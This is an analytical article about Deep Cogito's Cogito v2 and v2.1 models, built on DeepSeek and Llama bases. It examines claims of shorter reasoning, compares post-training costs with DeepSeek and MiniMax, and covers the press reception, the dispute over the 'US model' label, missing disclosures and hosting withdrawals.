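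A reasoning chain can also be short because the model already knows the problem. On the well-known Monty Hall puzzle, about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors, gpt-oss-120b recalled the answer almost at once. It reasoned at length only when the researchers changed the puzzle. On a benchmark, this kind of recall could be mistaken for intuition.

Reasoning length often varies widely even among models that don't use Deep Cogito's method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles with adjustable difficulty, and found that models with similar accuracy could differ sharply in how many tokens they used. A gap in length between Cogito and DeepSeek therefore need not come from Deep Cogito's method.

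The independent scores don't settle whether Cogito gained intuition or merely learned to be brief, either. A model that had only learned to be brief would probably still do well on knowledge questions but do worse on hard problems where checking helps, which is roughly the pattern in Artificial Analysis's results. But DeepSeek trained R1 0528 differently and probably with much more computing power, which could produce the same pattern even if Cogito's intuition were real.

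### The missing comparison

To isolate the effect of its signal, Deep Cogito would need to train two copies of the same base model on the same data, one with the signal on the reasoning chain and one without. It could then cap both models' reasoning chains at several different lengths and plot accuracy against length.

Suppose the copy trained without the signal scores 80% with chains of 10,000 tokens and 70% when cut off at 4,000. If the copy trained with the signal scores 70% at 4,000 tokens, it has only learned to stop sooner, which a user could achieve by setting a limit. If it scores 80%, the signal has taught it to reason more efficiently. A third copy, trained with a simple penalty per token, would show whether judging the thinking process helps more than just penalizing length. Deep Cogito would also need to report the results by difficulty, because an overall average could hide lower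 accuracy on hard questions behind shorter chains on easy ones.

Deep Cogito has published no such comparison, and outsiders can't run it without the company's training data. But they could test the original claim by giving the 671B v2 and R1 0528 the same questions, since the weights of both are public. The hardware requirement is a considerable obstacle. Deep Cogito says v2.1, which is the same size, needs at least eight Nvidia B200 chips at full precision. The test would show how much shorter the chains are and whether accuracy suffers, but it couldn't identify the cause because the two companies' training differs in too many ways.

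## What did the low cost cover, and how did outsiders judge the release?

Deep Cogito says it spent under $3.5 million on post-training eight models, ranging from 3B to 671B parameters. It says the figure "includes all costs", among them synthetic data, human data and more than a thousand training experiments. The company gives no breakdown by model or type of spending, and does not mention salaries. The figure excludes the pre-training of the base models, which Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had already paid for.

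A thousand experiments on $3.5 million would average less than $3,500 each, even if Deep Cogito had spent nothing on data or final training runs. DeepSeek assumes that renting one of its chips costs $2 an hour. At that rate, $3,500 pays for 512 chips for under three and a half hours, so most of the experiments were probably short or used small models.

Deep Cogito also thanks several cloud companies, including RunPod, Together AI and Nebius, for supporting the work. It doesn't say whether any of them provided free or discounted computing. If they did, another team would have to pay more than Deep Cogito reported to repeat the training.

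### What the base models cost

DeepSeek's cost figures for V3, the base of the 671B model, are much easier to check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the computing hours for each stage and multiplies them by an assumed rental price. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.328 million. Extending the amount of text the model could handle cost another $238,000 and post-training $10,000, for a total of $5.576 million.

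That total covers only the final training run. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Even the $10,000 for post-training is lower than the real cost of that stage, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from an R1-series model that DeepSeek had trained separately. Estimates of V3's full cost run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

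Llama 3.1 405B, the base of Cogito's 405B model, took far more computing to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts its training at 30.84 million hours on H100s, a faster Nvidia chip. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million. Adding the cost of V3's final run brings the total to about 19 times what Deep Cogito spent on eight models.

Deep Cogito presented its low spending as evidence that such innovations don't need "capital intensive infrastructure". That may be true of the post-training, but training the base models did require it. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s for almost two months.

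### The comparison with OpenAI

VentureBeat compared the $3.5 million with "the reported $100 million plus" for some of OpenAI's leading models. It did not give a source for the larger number, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given a similar one. He said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to a Reuters story published by CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Altman was talking about building models from scratch, whereas Deep Cogito had paid only for the last stage.

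A fairer comparison would add the cost of the base model. The cost of V3's final training run plus Deep Cogito's entire budget comes to about $9 million at most, still far below $100 million. But most of that saving would be due to DeepSeek's work, and if the higher estimates of V3's full cost are right, there may be no saving.

In September 2025, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* handled the same problem better by reporting both the $294,000 that DeepSeek had spent on R1 and the additional cost of roughly $6 million for the base model.

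### What post-training costs elsewhere

R1 is the closest comparison for Cogito's 671B, since both started from V3-Base. DeepSeek had not published R1's cost when Cogito v2 came out, so journalists could not have used it. According to the updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company spent $202,000 on the experimental forerunner R1-Zero, $10,000 on creating training examples and $82,000 on R1 itself. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spent about $530,000 on three weeks of reinforcement learning for its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

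| Work | Reported cost | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.576 million | One final run, including pre-training | Earlier research and experiments |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.294 million | R1-Zero, training examples and R1 | The base model and trials on a smaller model |
| MiniMax-M1 | $0.53 million | The reinforcement-learning stage | The base model and further pre-training |
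| Eight Cogito models | Under $3.5 million | Post-training, data and over 1,000 experiments | All the base models |

These figures make Deep Cogito's claim believable. In 2025 a developer could put a model with hundreds of billions of weights through a final round of post-training for well under $1 million. Deep Cogito's total is larger, but it covers more models and includes the experiments that DeepSeek left out. At that cost, a start-up with a seed round of $13 million could probably afford to develop a post-training method and apply it to some of the largest open models.

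The $3.5 million total doesn't show that Deep Cogito's method is cheaper than its rivals'. R1's $294,000 is about 8% of that total, so if the final training of Cogito's 671B model used a larger share of the budget, it cost more than R1 did. Deep Cogito has not disclosed the share. It also said it gave these models less compute than post-training usually needs, so part of the low cost may reflect limited training.

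### The first reception

Press coverage in the summer of 2025 mostly repeated what Deep Cogito had said. VentureBeat's article quoted Arora and the company's blog post but no independent researcher. Its examples came from Deep Cogito's internal testing. In one, the model had to work out that if Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Charlie's father, Alice is Charlie's grandmother. VentureBeat wrote that other open models falter when the question is slightly reworded, but did not name those models or say how often they failed.

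AI News (2025) attributed the cost figure to the company but stated the 60% reduction in reasoning as fact. It also wrote that "the performance data suggests it works", referring to Deep Cogito's own benchmark chart. Neither outlet reported running the models itself.

In a short note on the day of release, Willison wrote that distilling reasoning into the weights looked like the company's "unique contribution", and called it a form of self-improvement. He said he had not tried any of the models, so his note is a knowledgeable outsider's reading of the announcement and doesn't show whether the method works.

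Detailed accounts from people who used the models are hard to find. The day after v2.1 came out, one user wrote that they had been giving it problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with "exceptional" results. They did not list the problems, count the correct answers or compare the model with another, so the comment cannot be used to rank the model.

### "By a US company"

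That user was commenting on a post about Olmo 3 in Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, a family of open models, at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The commenter counted Cogito v2.1 as part of a revival of American open-source AI, and another reader asked whether it wasn't built on DeepSeek.

A reply that appears to be Lambert's confirmed that it was. The writer said they had suggested changing the explanations when Deep Cogito asked for feedback before the launch, and added "Alas". The writer also called base models "a crucial part of the stack that cannot be ignored". Other readers were harsher, and one called the company's explanations "a bit obfuscatory if not outright deceptive".

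The argument was about Deep Cogito's claim to have released the best open-weight model "by a US company". Read literally, the phrase describes the developer, not the origin of the base model. But Deep Cogito also wrote that v2.1 was ahead of "any other US open model", which counts v2.1 as a US model. The same post mentioned the DeepSeek base only in a footnote.

Deep Cogito had also dropped the word "deepseek" from the model's file name, where it stood in v2.

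Still, "deceptive" is too strong. Deep Cogito disclosed the base model on the day of release and said it had done the post-training in-house. DeepSeek's licence allows anyone to modify and rename the model. The full post made the model's origin clear, though a buyer who read only the headline claim would probably have missed it.

The footnote dated the DeepSeek base model to November 2024, but The Decoder pointed out that V3-Base did not come out until December. The outlet therefore guessed that Deep Cogito had used R1-Lite, an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model. The guess was wrong, because the model cards for both the 671B v2 and v2.1 list DeepSeek-V3-Base. Deep Cogito probably got the November date wrong.

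One reader defended the company by asking when a modified model has changed so much that its base no longer matters, imagining an iterative process that starts with DeepSeek's model and ends with completely different weights. This argument might work for a model that had gone through many generations of Deep Cogito's training, but the company went back to DeepSeek's base for v2.1, so the model had not moved further from that base with each release. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone could measure how far post-training moved them, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

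The label matters commercially because some companies refuse to use Chinese models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Lambert wrote in May 2025 that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use open models from Qwen and DeepSeek because they are Chinese. Many of these companies worry that a Chinese developer could have compromised a model's output. Lambert thinks the models are probably safe, but current techniques cannot rule out the problem without the training data.

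American post-training doesn't remove that worry, because Deep Cogito can change how the model behaves but can't show a customer what DeepSeek trained the base on. A bank or government contractor that bans DeepSeek would have to decide whether the ban extends to models derived from it. One Interconnects commenter warned that companies might later have to remove such models from their products.

Lambert had a reason to stress the importance of base models, since his team trained its own base for Olmo 3, a contender for leading American open model. His interest doesn't weaken the factual point, which Deep Cogito conceded in its footnote.

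### What outsiders can inspect

According to the European Open Source AI Index, little of the work on v2.1 is public beyond the weights and the MIT licence. Deep Cogito has a code repository for Cogito v2, but the index found no training code in it. The index also found no scientific paper, preprint, datasheet describing the training data or information about the hardware. The model card mainly explains how to run the model.

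DeepSeek disclosed little about its pre-training data either. The index records only that the data was 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English text. Even if Deep Cogito published everything it had, outsiders would still not know what the base model was trained on.

Besides confusing Deep Cogito with Snowflake, the index's entry dates the release to October 2025, a month early. Those errors concern the background, not the audit, and Deep Cogito's releases give no reason to doubt the index's account of what is missing.

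The $3.5 million figure is also hard to check because Deep Cogito published only a total, with no hardware information. DeepSeek published its computing hours, so readers can recalculate its figures with a different rental price.

### Customers and hosts

Investors have given Deep Cogito its strongest public support. But everyone who joined the August 2026 round benefits if others think well of the company, so their endorsements are weak evidence of the quality of its models. Zscaler's decision to use Deep Cogito's services as well as invest is better evidence, though a company may buy from a start-up partly to support its own investment.

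Public access to the models was shrinking at the same time. Deep Cogito named six services that offered v2.1 at launch, including OpenRouter, Fireworks AI and Together AI. According to its *Deprecations* page, Together AI removed v2.1 from its shared service on 21 August 2026, five days before Deep Cogito announced its new funding. Artificial Analysis now lists no public service for the model.

Together AI removed the 671B v2 on 19 November 2025, the day v2.1 replaced it. The company no longer rents hardware for either model on demand, so a customer who wants to run one there would need a monthly reservation.

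Withdrawals like these are common and don't mean that a model is bad. Together AI also dropped DeepSeek-R1 in May 2026. It removed Kimi K2 Thinking, which Understanding AI had called arguably the best open model in the world, four months after its release, while Cogito v2.1 lasted nine months. But Moonshot, which makes Kimi, had newer models for Together AI to offer, and Deep Cogito had not released a successor.

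The age of their base models may have hurt the smaller Cogito models. The 109B lost its last provider on OpenRouter in February 2026, four days after Together AI withdrew the underlying Llama 4 Scout from its shared service. Together AI removed a version of Llama 3.1 405B on the same day as Scout. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but hosts had less reason to keep modified versions of models their customers were abandoning.

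Baseten's *Cogito v2 671B* page still offers the older model for deployment, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the downloaded weights. Public hosting lists also leave out the custom models that Deep Cogito's customers develop from their own data, which could be in heavy use.

Without a public service, though, v2.1 has missed out on newer outside tests as well as users. Artificial Analysis has replaced its old tests with harder ones, many of which have models carry out long tasks with software tools. It has no results for Cogito v2.1 on any of them.
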